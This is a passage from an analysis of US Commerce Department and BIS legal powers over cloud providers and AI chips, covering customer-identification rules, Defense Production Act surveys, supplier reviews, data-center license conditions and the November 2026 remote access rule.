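Another objection is that hackers would lie about their identities. SIIA pointed to stolen identities and front companies that conceal the real owner, and warned that false names could mislead investigators. A skilled foreign intelligence service would surely evade the checks. For less capable hackers, a passport check adds cost and delay each time they need a new account, and access logs might show that twenty supposed customers share the same few IP addresses. The comments contain no measurement of how many attacks the checks would stop, and BIS wrote that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits.

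Customers who dislike the checks could move to foreign providers that the rule doesn't cover. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* noted that US allies hadn't announced similar requirements, so American companies might face a disadvantage. Exemptions for well-run providers would reduce this disadvantage, and matching rules in allied countries would reduce it more. BIS has since partly addressed the problem for advanced chips through export controls, because the November 2026 rule that Morrison Foerster describes applies to the chips even in foreign-owned data centers.

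### What the end of Biden's AI order changed

SIIA had asked BIS to split the proposal and handle the two executive orders separately, because the AI provisions were less developed. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he directed agencies to review their actions under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his AI policy. The revocation did not automatically withdraw the proposal, but each part now needs a legal basis in the remaining order, Executive Order 13984.

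| Part of the proposal | Original basis | Basis after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and records for foreign customers | Order 13984, section 1 | Unchanged |
| Exemption for providers with programs against abuse | Order 13984, section 1 | Unchanged |
| Special measures | Order 13984, section 2 | Unchanged |
| Annual certification and assessments | Mainly a way to enforce the CIP | Arguable, as a means of enforcing section 1 |
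| CIPs for foreign resellers | Order 14110, section 4.2(d) | Arguable under Order 13984 |
| Reports on AI training | Order 14110, section 4.2(c) | None in either order |

The duty to police resellers is the closest case. BIS attributed it to Biden's order, and a challenger could ask why Biden needed to add it if the 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, already allowed it. But section 1 of the 2021 order calls for procedures to verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee", and the order names foreign resellers as part of the problem. If a US provider must verify the people to whom a reseller rents its machines, making the reseller do the checking is an obvious way to comply. BIS could probably keep the duty on this basis, though rewriting the justification would be safer. It would be harder to defend cutting off a reseller that keeps good records merely because it "increases the risk" of hacking,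 since the 2021 order has its own procedure for banning resellers.

Executive Order 13984 can't support the proposed reports on AI training, because it requires providers to identify customers and keep records, but not to report the customers' AI projects to Commerce. BIS wouldn't need to change the proposed regulation's list of legal authorities, which omits Executive Order 14110, but the President would have to issue a new order directing Commerce to require the reports. IEEPA probably provides enough power for such an order.

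### Where the rulemaking stood in late 2026

BIS had not issued a final rule by early December 2026, so no provider has to run a CIP under the proposal. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists the close of public comments on April 29, 2024 as the last step.

The Department of Commerce's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), published on August 14, lists regulations the department is working on and covers the year to the end of October 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, which summarizes the department's trade-related entries, doesn't name the customer-identification rule among those due within a year, planned for later, completed or withdrawn. The firm's summary of the spring 2025 agenda, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules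 on DOC Docket*, doesn't name it either. These omissions make it look unlikely that BIS was about to finish the rule, but they don't prove that BIS has dropped it, because both summaries concentrate on international trade and could have left out a cybersecurity rule.

If the rule really is missing from the agenda, BIS may face an administrative obstacle to issuing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations* quotes Trump's Executive Order 14192, under which agencies generally may not issue a regulation that wasn't in the latest agenda. But the order exempts national security regulations, and BIS would presumably classify this rule as one.

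BIS could finalize the customer-identification and special-measures provisions without the AI reporting requirement, since agencies may drop parts of a proposal after taking comments. Adding new duties aimed at Chinese AI developers would probably require a new proposal. BIS planned to give providers up to a year to comply after publishing a final rule, so a rule issued in January 2027 might not take full effect until January 2028.

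## Two other domestic powers: industrial surveys and reviews of foreign technology suppliers

The customer-identification rule is unfinished, and export controls mostly do not cover data centers in the United States. BIS has two other powers that apply domestically, without any export. It can require companies to answer surveys about their industry, and it can ban or restrict technology from suppliers linked to certain foreign governments.

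### Questions under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the President could ensure American industry was able to supply the country's defense. Section 705 of the act (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the President demand reports, records and sworn testimony from "any person" and inspect their premises. The demand must be "necessary or appropriate" to administering or enforcing the act, a purpose that includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. President Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012 through Executive Order 13603, and the department passed it on to BIS.

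BIS usually studies one industry at a time. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America published an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey roughly 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to 3D printing for the military.

On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large AI models, as Biden's Executive Order 14110 required. That September, it proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter. BIS reasoned that weapons makers increasingly build AI into their products, so the government needs to know whether American companies can supply models that are reliable and hard to attack. This is a sensible reason to ask about cybersecurity, but a weaker one for another of BIS's topics, whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons. That question is mainly about a product's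 danger and only indirectly about industry's capacity to supply it.

### Who would have had to report

The duty would have covered US persons, including the foreign branches of American companies, that did either of the following or planned to within six months:

- train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster with network connections faster than 300 gigabits a second and a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training.

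Reaching the second threshold takes about 100,000 H100s, or fewer of the faster chips released since. BIS estimated in 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The wording about clusters may not have covered machines a company already owned, although BIS's explanation of the rule suggests the agency meant to include them.

A company would have emailed BIS each quarter to say what it was planning. BIS would then have sent it questions, with 30 days to reply. They had to cover:

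- the company's training activities, and how it protected them physically and against hackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected those;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities;
- other information about safety, reliability or national security risks.

None of these four topics covers who rents the machines. The Shanghai developer would not have had to report its own training runs, because it is not a US person. An American cloud company would have had to report a large enough cluster, and BIS could also have asked about its tenants, because the proposal allowed questions on other topics.

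### Why a question is not an order

If a cloud company tells BIS that any of its engineers can copy a customer's model weights, BIS can ask for more detail, examine the company's records and inspect the building. But section 705 doesn't allow BIS to order the company to restrict access. The company has met its legal duty by answering truthfully.

Other parts of the act let the government change what companies do. It can require a company to put certain defense contracts ahead of other work, and it can use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Officials could attach security terms to a purchase or a loan, but only companies that took the work or the money would have to follow them. A general cybersecurity standard for cloud providers needs another legal basis.

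Reporting might still improve security, because executives don't like telling the government every quarter that they haven't fixed a known weakness. But the fine for refusing to answer is small. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the maximum at $10,000, which a cloud provider earns in one hour from 5,000 chips at $2 each. The act also allows up to a year in prison for a willful refusal, which probably worries executives more.

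Section 705 looks more useful for finding out who a cloud company's customers are. BIS could argue that it needs to know how much American computing goes to foreign customers, since the military might need that capacity in a crisis. Totals by country would serve this purpose well, and the names of the largest customers might too, but BIS wouldn't need copies of passports to measure capacity. The power to require records is limited in the same way. BIS could tell providers to keep records that help it study the industry, but it would struggle to justify a full KYC program on that basis.

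Section 705 has one advantage over the AI training reports that BIS proposed in January 2024. It expressly provides for subpoenas, and under the Stored Communications Act a subpoena is enough to get a customer's basic details. BIS could therefore get those details about particular accounts without the customer's consent, as long as it could connect the request to a study of the industry. It would generally have to keep the answers confidential.

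### The proposal and the statute in December 2026

BIS never put the quarterly reporting requirement into effect, so no company has to file the reports. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the proposal as not final in November 2024. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 two months later, and BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule since, though it may not have formally withdrawn it.

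The revocation removed the instruction to collect the information, but BIS's power to collect it comes from the Defense Production Act and Executive Order 13603. Trump amended the 2012 order in September 2026, but that change was about energy, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026), a report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. BIS could probably send AI companies another one-time survey without writing a new rule, as it did in January 2024.

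As of early December 2026, the more immediate problem is that BIS will lose its survey power within days unless Congress renews the act. Most of the act is temporary, and section 705 is not among the permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress extended the act to September 30, 2026, and then to December 11 through a clause in a spending bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026). *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026) reports that the President signed that bill on September 2.

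Congress will probably renew the Defense Production Act, perhaps after a lapse. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, but let it lapse for ten months in 1990 and 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, a company could reasonably refuse to answer a new survey.

A longer renewal could also limit what BIS may ask for. The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, would extend the statute to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine to $100,000. It would also bar the President from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning information whose disclosure could cause someone substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. That would rule out requests for passport copies and probably for the home addresses of a customer's owners, though BIS should still be able to request the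 names of corporate customers. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but it had no Senate counterpart as of August.

### The test for foreign technology suppliers

Executive Order 13873, which Trump signed in May 2019 under IEEPA, gives the Commerce Department much stronger powers over a narrower group of companies. The order covers transactions in information and communications technology and services, including software, network equipment and cloud computing. BIS's technology office, OICTS, applies the department's rules, which are in 15 CFR part 791.

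The department can act if a transaction meets two conditions. First, a person or company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or can direct must have designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the technology. The department's list of adversaries includes China and Russia. A company headquartered in China falls in this group, and its American subsidiary can too, even though export control law treats the subsidiary as a US person.

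Second, the transaction must pose at least one of three risks:

- an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of American information and communications technology;
- an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy;
- an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans.

The third risk is so broad that the first condition is the main limit on the power. A transaction includes buying or using technology, as well as continuing services such as software updates and data hosting. The department can therefore act against a service that Americans have been using for years.

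### How a review works

BIS can open a review on its own initiative or after another agency refers a case. The review then goes through these steps:

1. The department checks that the transaction is within the rules and assesses the risk. It can demand documents, and once it has notified the parties, they must preserve their records.
2. It consults other agencies, including the departments responsible for defense, justice and homeland security.
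3. If it still sees an undue or unacceptable risk, it issues an initial determination that explains why and proposes a ban or conditions.
4. The parties normally have 30 days to respond. They can dispute the findings or offer changes that would reduce the risk.
5. The department consults the other agencies again and makes a final determination to allow the transaction, allow it with conditions or ban it.

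The rules contain no fixed list of conditions. The department could require a cloud provider to store American customers' data in the United States, keep staff in China from logging in to its servers, let an outside firm inspect its code, or accept regular audits. These would be binding cybersecurity duties, and a provider that broke them would face IEEPA's penalties.

### The Kaspersky ban

The rules took effect in March 2021, but OICTS used them little at first. *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a February client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, called OICTS a "nascent office" with little enforcement activity. OICTS then banned Kaspersky in June 2024.

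The case had begun in 2021. Antivirus software can read almost any file on a computer, and it regularly downloads new code from its maker. The department concluded that the Russian government could use its authority over Kaspersky to obtain Americans' data, install malicious software or withhold updates. The department did not have to show that Kaspersky had done any of this, because the test concerns risk.

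Kaspersky offered to let a trusted third party verify the security of its products. The Commerce Department rejected the offer because it thought no such measure would address Russia's power over the company. That reasoning would be hard for any supplier to answer, because changing its software wouldn't exempt it from its home country's laws.

From July 20, 2024, the ban barred Kaspersky from selling covered products to new American customers. From September 29, it also barred the company from updating software that existing customers had installed, and antivirus software soon becomes nearly useless without updates. Customers could keep using the software without penalty. The ban left out Kaspersky's security training and its reports on hacking threats, neither of which gives the company the same access to customers' computers. Kaspersky closed its American business.

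### Chinese-owned clouds in the United States

The argument against Kaspersky applies quite well to a Chinese cloud company with American customers. A cloud provider controls the machines that hold its customers' data and can shut them off, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

Reuters reported in January 2022 that the Commerce Department was reviewing the cloud business of Alibaba, a Chinese company that has offered cloud servers in California and Virginia. The review included how Alibaba stored American customers' data and whether the Chinese government could obtain that data or cut off access to it. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that the department had sent the American arm of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, a preliminary finding that its role in American networks and cloud services was a security risk. Neither case appears to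 have ended in a published ban.

Alibaba would probably have a better argument for conditions instead of a ban than Kaspersky did. An American customer can encrypt stored data and keep the key so Alibaba can't read it, but antivirus software has to read the files it scans. Encryption helps less when the customer is running a program, because the processor normally has to work on readable data. It also doesn't stop Alibaba from turning off the server. A ban on a cloud that hosts news sites or private email would also face the objections that defeated the TikTok hosting ban in 2020.

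The department can set rules for a whole industry instead of proceeding one company at a time. In January 2025, it used the same powers to issue a rule on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. Carmakers must check where certain parts and software come from and file declarations of compliance. A similar rule for data centers could make American cloud companies check their equipment and remove Chinese-made network switches or management software.

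### Suppliers and customers

A rule like that would require cloud companies to know their suppliers, which is a different duty from KYC. When the Shanghai developer rents 5,000 chips from the American company in Virginia, the developer is the customer. No Chinese company supplies the computing, so Executive Order 13873 gives the Commerce Department no obvious way to stop the rental or require an identity check.

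The department could require KYC from a Chinese-owned provider as a condition of staying in business. If Chinese hackers were renting that provider's servers in Virginia to attack American networks, identity checks would reduce the risk from its service. The department could not impose the same condition on American competitors just because hackers use them too. Executive Order 13984 was written to address hackers' use of American providers.

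| Situation | Survey power (section 705) | Supplier reviews (Executive Order 13873) |
|---|---|---|
| An American company rents chips in Virginia to a Shanghai developer | BIS can ask about the cluster and probably its largest customers, but can't stop the rental | Does not apply if the equipment and software have no link to an adversary |
| The same company runs its data center with Chinese management software | BIS can ask about the software and how the company secures it | The department can ban the software or set security conditions |
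| A Chinese-owned cloud in Virginia rents servers to a bakery in Ohio | BIS can survey the provider | The department can ban the service or require security measures, and KYC if it reduces the risk |
| A Malaysian company rents chips in Malaysia to a Shanghai developer | BIS has little practical means of making the company answer | Does not apply without a link to the United States |

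## Security and screening duties attached to chip licenses

BIS can't easily make a company in Abu Dhabi answer a survey or check its customers. But if exporters need a license to send the company advanced American chips for its data center, BIS can withhold the license until the company agrees to BIS's terms. BIS has used this leverage to ask foreign data centers for guards, staff vetting, customer lists and inspections.

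### How a foreign company can violate an American license

The license holder is usually the exporter, such as an American chipmaker, and the data center appears in the license only as the recipient. The data center can still break the law by ignoring the license's conditions. ECRA makes it unlawful for any "person", not just a US person, to violate a license or other authorization under the statute (50 U.S.C. § 4819). The EAR also expressly forbid violating a license's terms or conditions.

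Suppose BIS allows a chipmaker to ship 5,000 chips to a data center in Abu Dhabi on condition that the data center rents none of them to companies headquartered in China. The chipmaker must tell the data center about the condition in writing, and BIS can require a signed acknowledgment. If the data center later rents 1,000 of the chips to a developer headquartered in Shanghai, the rental isn't an export under BIS's 2009 letter, but the data center has still violated the license condition. The civil penalty can reach about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a willful violation is a crime.

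BIS might struggle to collect a fine in Abu Dhabi. It has more immediate leverage through the chipmaker, because the EAR forbid anyone to service an item they know was involved in a violation. Once the chipmaker learns of the rental, it has to stop repairing those chips, and BIS can refuse the data center's next license.

The EAR's ban on false statements to BIS covers statements made through someone else, so it also applies to a data center that tries to get chips by giving the exporter a false customer list to pass on.

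The conditions still have to serve ECRA's purposes. BIS can easily defend a limit on who uses the chips, but it would have trouble defending a requirement that the data center buy American office furniture. Few companies would challenge a condition in court, since ECRA exempts BIS from ordinary judicial review. A company that thinks a condition goes too far will usually negotiate or do without the chips.

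### Approving a data center in advance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a program for "validated end users", trusted companies in China and India that could receive certain items without a separate license for each shipment. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* opened the program to data centers in other countries where advanced chips need a license, except countries under a US arms embargo. The United Arab Emirates was one of the countries that qualified.

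Under this program, BIS deals with the data center's operator as well as the exporter. The operator has to describe:

- its current and potential customers, unless a law forbids it to disclose them or the circumstances are exceptional;
- its business ties to organizations on US blacklists;
- physical security at each site, and which employees can enter or log in;
- its cybersecurity plan, including compliance with standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST);
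- how it logs activity and, if it is a cloud provider, how it manages tenants' identities and access;
- how much computing each type of use requires;
- how it keeps prohibited suppliers and technology out.

The estimate of computing needs could help operators check customers. If a tenant says it needs 200 chips for weather forecasting and then uses 4,000, the operator has a reason to ask what it is running.

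A committee that includes the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviews the application. The host government must also assure the United States that the technology will be used safely and securely, so a well-run company can be turned down because of its government.

If the committee approves, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends the operator a letter listing the items it may receive and the conditions. BIS said these conditions could include barring anyone who works for a company on the Entity List, admitting American inspectors and limiting how much computing the operator provides to countries of concern. Under this authorization, the operator may move the chips between its own approved sites but may not pass them to another company in the same country.

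Every six months, the operator reports its chip inventory, how it is using its computing power and who its customers are. Under the customer-identification rule BIS proposed in January 2024, an American provider would ordinarily report only how many customers it has. An approved data center in Abu Dhabi could therefore have to tell BIS more about its customers than one in Virginia would.

Under the October 2024 rule, each applicant describes its own security precautions, and officials decide whether they are good enough. Because there is no single minimum standard, BIS can ask more of a riskier site, but an operator can't know before applying how much it will have to spend.

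### The standards in the AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote much more specific standards in its AI Diffusion Rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025). The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any country. BIS would review applications based partly on "the security requirements agreed to by the recipient".

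The rule also split the data center program in two. A company headquartered in the United States or a close ally could apply for "universal" status and use one authorization in many countries. Other companies could apply for "national" status, which covered a particular country and required an arrangement between its government and the United States. Companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau could not apply for either status.

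The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* set out the terms. BIS titled the enforcement clause "Adherence to This Agreement", an unusual heading for a regulation but an accurate one. These were the main security terms:

| Area | What the operator would have agreed to |
|---|---|
| General cybersecurity | Meet NIST's control catalog at the level of FedRAMP High, which US agencies use for their most sensitive unclassified cloud data, plus nine further controls |
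| Outside checks | Get an accredited assessor to attest to compliance every year |
| Buildings | Have no windows in the server core; have guards on patrol around the clock, or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response |
| Chips | Detect tampering, prevent seizure, track shipments and report thefts within 30 days |
| Staff | Vet everyone with unescorted access; exclude people who have worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
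| Model weights | Store the weights of the most advanced models on devices that no other organization uses |

FedRAMP High alone involves roughly 400 controls. A large American cloud company that sells to federal agencies would already have much of this in place, but a new operator in Jakarta might have to redesign its building and systems.

The terms also limited how fast data could leave any system with access to a protected model's weights. If someone could copy the whole model through an interface within six months at its normal output rate, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed connection, such as one for asking the model questions. For a one-terabyte model, the limit is about 63 kilobytes a second. A chatbot answering a few hundred people at once could exceed that in text alone, so commercial services would normally be restricted to the narrow connection.

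Operators also needed BIS's permission to train the largest closed models for a company headquartered outside the United States and its listed allies. The rule's threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, or about 32,000 H100 chips running for three months under the assumptions used earlier. Customers could still rent chips to run existing models. Operators also had to prevent use by the Chinese military and abuses such as unlawful surveillance, which would be hard for an IaaS provider that can't see what its customers are running.

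BIS required operators to conduct "end user due diligence" and keep five years of records, and it could audit both the records and the buildings. An operator could hardly comply without knowing where its customers were headquartered, but BIS didn't say which identity documents to collect, so the operator would have had to design the checks itself.

### Terms that followed a company home

Many of the Diffusion Rule's terms applied to a whole company, including its parents and subsidiaries, whereas an ordinary license condition applies only to the chips in a particular sale. An American cloud company that wanted to send chips to Malaysia more easily would therefore have had to accept limits on its business elsewhere.

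An American company with universal status could put no more than half of its AI computing power outside the United States. It could put no more than 25 percent in countries other than the United States and its listed allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one country in that group. With a million identical chips, it could have installed up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 across the whole group, including Malaysia, but it would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

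The limit on training models for foreign customers had no exception for machines in the United States. Read literally, it would have required an American company with universal status to get BIS's approval before renting 40,000 chips in Virginia to the Shanghai developer for a very large training run. ECRA's controls on items don't cover that rental, but BIS could have restricted it because the company would have consented to the limit in return for permission to ship other chips abroad.

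A challenger might argue that BIS was using foreign licenses to regulate a domestic service. BIS could answer that it was judging whether the company as a whole was trustworthy enough for a broad authorization, and that the company could apply for separate licenses instead. That answer seems fairly good for rules about ownership and security. It is weaker for a requirement to keep a share of chips in the United States, which has less to do with whether the operator can secure its foreign sites.

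### A rule that stayed on the books

In May 2025, BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule, days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The main cybersecurity and staff vetting standards weren't due until January 2026, so no data center had to meet them under the rule. The standards were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

The announcement left it unclear whether the parts of the rule that had codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance still applied, according to Morrison Foerster. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the decision created an opening for sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies outside China, and that nobody knew how many chips were sold this way in the following year. BIS issued guidance in May 2026 to close the opening, but the guidance didn't require data centers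 to stop using chips they had already received or suppliers to stop servicing them. BIS has much less leverage over operators after the chips are delivered.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster says this removed "most" of the rule, since BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

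The status of the October 2024 data center program is less clear. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reports that BIS removed the "Data Center VEU framework" from the section of the EAR that contained it. BIS may have removed the whole program or only the universal and national versions. It describes the change as rescinding what the Diffusion Rule had added, which suggests that the original program survives. An operator should check the amended section before planning an application.

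The rescission removed the old security standards as general terms for approved data centers, but ECRA still lets BIS write them into individual licenses. BIS could require a particular recipient to employ guards, undergo annual assessments or use dedicated storage for model weights.

### Selling H200s to China

The most detailed know-your-customer (KYC) terms now apply to data centers in China. On January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for licenses to export certain chips from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS now decides these applications case by case if the exporter provides a set of certifications. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule doesn't mention changing this policy, so the policy is probably still in force.

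The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. AMD's MI325X just qualifies at about 20,900, but Nvidia's newer B200 is well over the limit.

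The exporter has to give BIS a description of the Chinese recipient's KYC procedures and physical security. It must also confirm that no military, weapons or blacklisted user will get the chips or remote access to them. If the recipient plans to rent the chips out, further terms apply:

- The exporter must list the intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there.
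- The recipient and its customers may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users who aren't disclosed on the license, unless BIS authorizes it.
- They may not give barred users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips, even indirectly.

If a cloud company in Hangzhou wanted 2,000 H200s, the list of remote users would be close to a complete customer list, because nearly all its customers would be in China. The company could serve an ordinary online retailer once the exporter had named the retailer, but it could not serve a blacklisted surveillance company.

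The terms on trained models may matter more than the customer list. Chinese developers often publish their model weights for anyone to download, which transfers them to people no license could name in advance. Read literally, the rule would bar a developer from publishing a model trained on these H200s unless BIS agreed. A developer that ran the model as a public chatbot would also have to keep the Chinese military from using it, which would be difficult if anyone can sign up with a phone number. The wording supports this reading, though BIS may not have intended the terms to reach this far.

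The policy is vaguer about customer checks. BIS calls for "rigorous" KYC procedures in its explanation of the rule, but the regulatory text requires only a description of them and sets no minimum for identity documents or ownership checks. It also requires a list of "intended" remote users but doesn't specify how the recipient should report a customer who signs up after the chips arrive. BIS could address this by including a schedule for updating the list in each license.

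BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year and estimated the extra paperwork at 28.3 hours in total, or 17 minutes per application. No exporter could describe a foreign data center's security, collect its customer list and prepare the required supply data in that time. The estimate is even lower than the 29.7 minutes BIS estimates for an ordinary license application, so it is a poor measure of the policy's burden.

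BIS can use "any methods it deems appropriate" to check the certifications. But American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China, and Beijing has little reason to help them find out whether its military is using the chips. BIS can verify the chips' technical specifications more easily, because an independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before the shipment leaves the United States.

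### A license can serve other bargains

Some conditions in the China policy concern supply and sales volume rather than who uses the chips. The exporter must show that its sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them. The total computing power of a given chip model exported to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers, so an exporter that has shipped 400,000 identical chips to American customers could send up to 200,000 to China.

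According to a summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that the United States would allow the sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The January rule contains no such fee, probably because BIS couldn't legally charge one. ECRA forbids BIS to charge for processing a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The testing requirement lets the government avoid both prohibitions, because chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing, and the government can collect an import duty when they arrive.

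License conditions may not be a stable security policy, because officials who can trade access to chips for revenue or domestic supply may accept weaker customer checks in return. A general rule is harder to weaken through deals with individual buyers.

### Companies with no license to lose

BIS can negotiate security and screening duties only with companies that need a license. The worldwide license requirement is gone, so a German company that buys chips for a data center in Frankfurt and serves only European customers generally doesn't need one. The November 2026 rule added a license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, but it exempts recipients with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. BIS can therefore demand customer checks from a Malaysian operator as a condition of a license, while an American company's data center there may not need a license. The American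 company may face separate duties if it rents large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

Small operators can also avoid these duties by using older chips that don't need a license, or by renting capacity from someone else. A second-tier reseller may never see the license. Unless the conditions require the data center to make its resellers run the same checks, BIS might receive a customer list that names one Singapore reseller but none of the hundred companies it serves.

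The public often can't tell what an operator has agreed to. BIS publishes the names of validated end users but sets many of their conditions in individual letters. ECRA also generally requires BIS to keep information about license applications confidential unless disclosure is in the national interest. Companies have good reason to want confidentiality, since a published security plan would help thieves. But a startup in Jakarta may not know that its provider reports its name to BIS every six months, and a competing data center can't see what it would have to offer to get the same chips. BIS could publish standard terms and keep only the site plans and customer names secret, much as it did with the Diffusion Rule's security standards.

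## The remote access rule of November 2026

Operators have no reason to accept BIS's terms unless they need a license, and the remote access rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires many more of them to get one. Under section 744.24, which the rule added to the EAR, a data center in Osaka or Frankfurt that can otherwise buy American chips freely may need BIS's permission because of the customers who rent the chips.

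### Which chips and which customers

Section 744.24 requires a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the person doing so knows the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A Hong Kong headquarters also counts, because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China.

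According to Morrison Foerster, the items are chips in the EAR's category 3A090, computers in category 4A090, other products that contain such chips, and related software and technology. The rule leaves out high-bandwidth memory, a component that feeds data to AI chips. American cloud companies are not exempt from section 744.24. Their exemption applies to a different part of the rule, which requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Stan reports that this exemption depends on monthly filings.

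The BIS rule covers "direct or indirect" access to computing provided "to or for" a listed company. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by selling to a reseller it knows will rent the machines to a developer in Shanghai. The word "for" probably also covers an operator that trains a model on the developer's behalf and hands over only the result.

Knowledge has its usual EAR meaning in section 744.24, but unlike the May 2025 policy statement, the section doesn't require the operator to know of any military purpose. An operator needs a license even to rent chips to a Shanghai company that translates comic books, if the company rents enough of them.

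Whether a company breaks the rule depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. Suppose a supplier ships 5,000 chips to an operator in Osaka that has only Japanese customers, and two years later the operator rents 1,000 of them to the Shanghai developer. The supplier has not broken the rule if it had no reason to expect this when it shipped the chips. The operator needs a license for the rental because BIS treats the new use as a transfer. It would need one even if it had bought the chips second-hand.

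The license test depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on who its shareholders are. A startup run from Singapore by engineers from Hangzhou, with money from several Chinese funds, seems to fall outside the test as long as no Chinese company is its ultimate parent. Chinese founders therefore have a reason to move their companies' headquarters abroad, and BIS will have to decide which of those moves are real.

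### How much computing is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). BIS has used TPP to classify chips since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of times per second, in trillions, that a chip can multiply two numbers and add the product to a third. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chipmakers do in their data sheets, so the advertised speed already includes this doubling. If a chip is rated at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

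An H100, like the H200, has a TPP of about 15,800 on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP on 8-bit numbers is the same, because it processes them twice as fast but each has half as many bits. Some of Nvidia's advertised speeds are twice as high because they assume the chip can skip half of the numbers. Those speeds don't count, and an operator that used them would think it had reached the threshold with half as many chips.

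| Chip | Trillion operations a second (16-bit) | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | about 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | about 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | about 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 335 |

A cluster of 760 H100s is small by the standards of AI training. It fits in 95 servers, draws about one megawatt and costs around $1.1 million a month to rent at $2 per chip per hour. Running for three months at 40 percent of its top speed, it would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. At that rate it would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, the threshold for reporting training runs in Biden's AI order. The low number makes more sense if BIS is also worried about Chinese companies running or adapting existing models, and its explanation of the rule mentions both running and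 training models.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a rental lasts. A Chinese customer that rents 700 H100s for two years gets almost 17 times as much computing as one that rents 1,000 for a month, but only the second rental exceeds the threshold.

It is less clear whose chips to add together. Suppose twenty unrelated Chinese companies each rent 50 H100s from the same data center. Together they rent 1,000 chips, or about 15.8 million TPP, though no single customer comes close to 12 million. BIS refers in one place to computing for "companies" and in another to computing for "an entity". The word "aggregate" suggests adding all the customers' chips together, and Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider using separate machines for customers from these countries. An operator would be unwise to assume that the 12 million applies to each customer separately.

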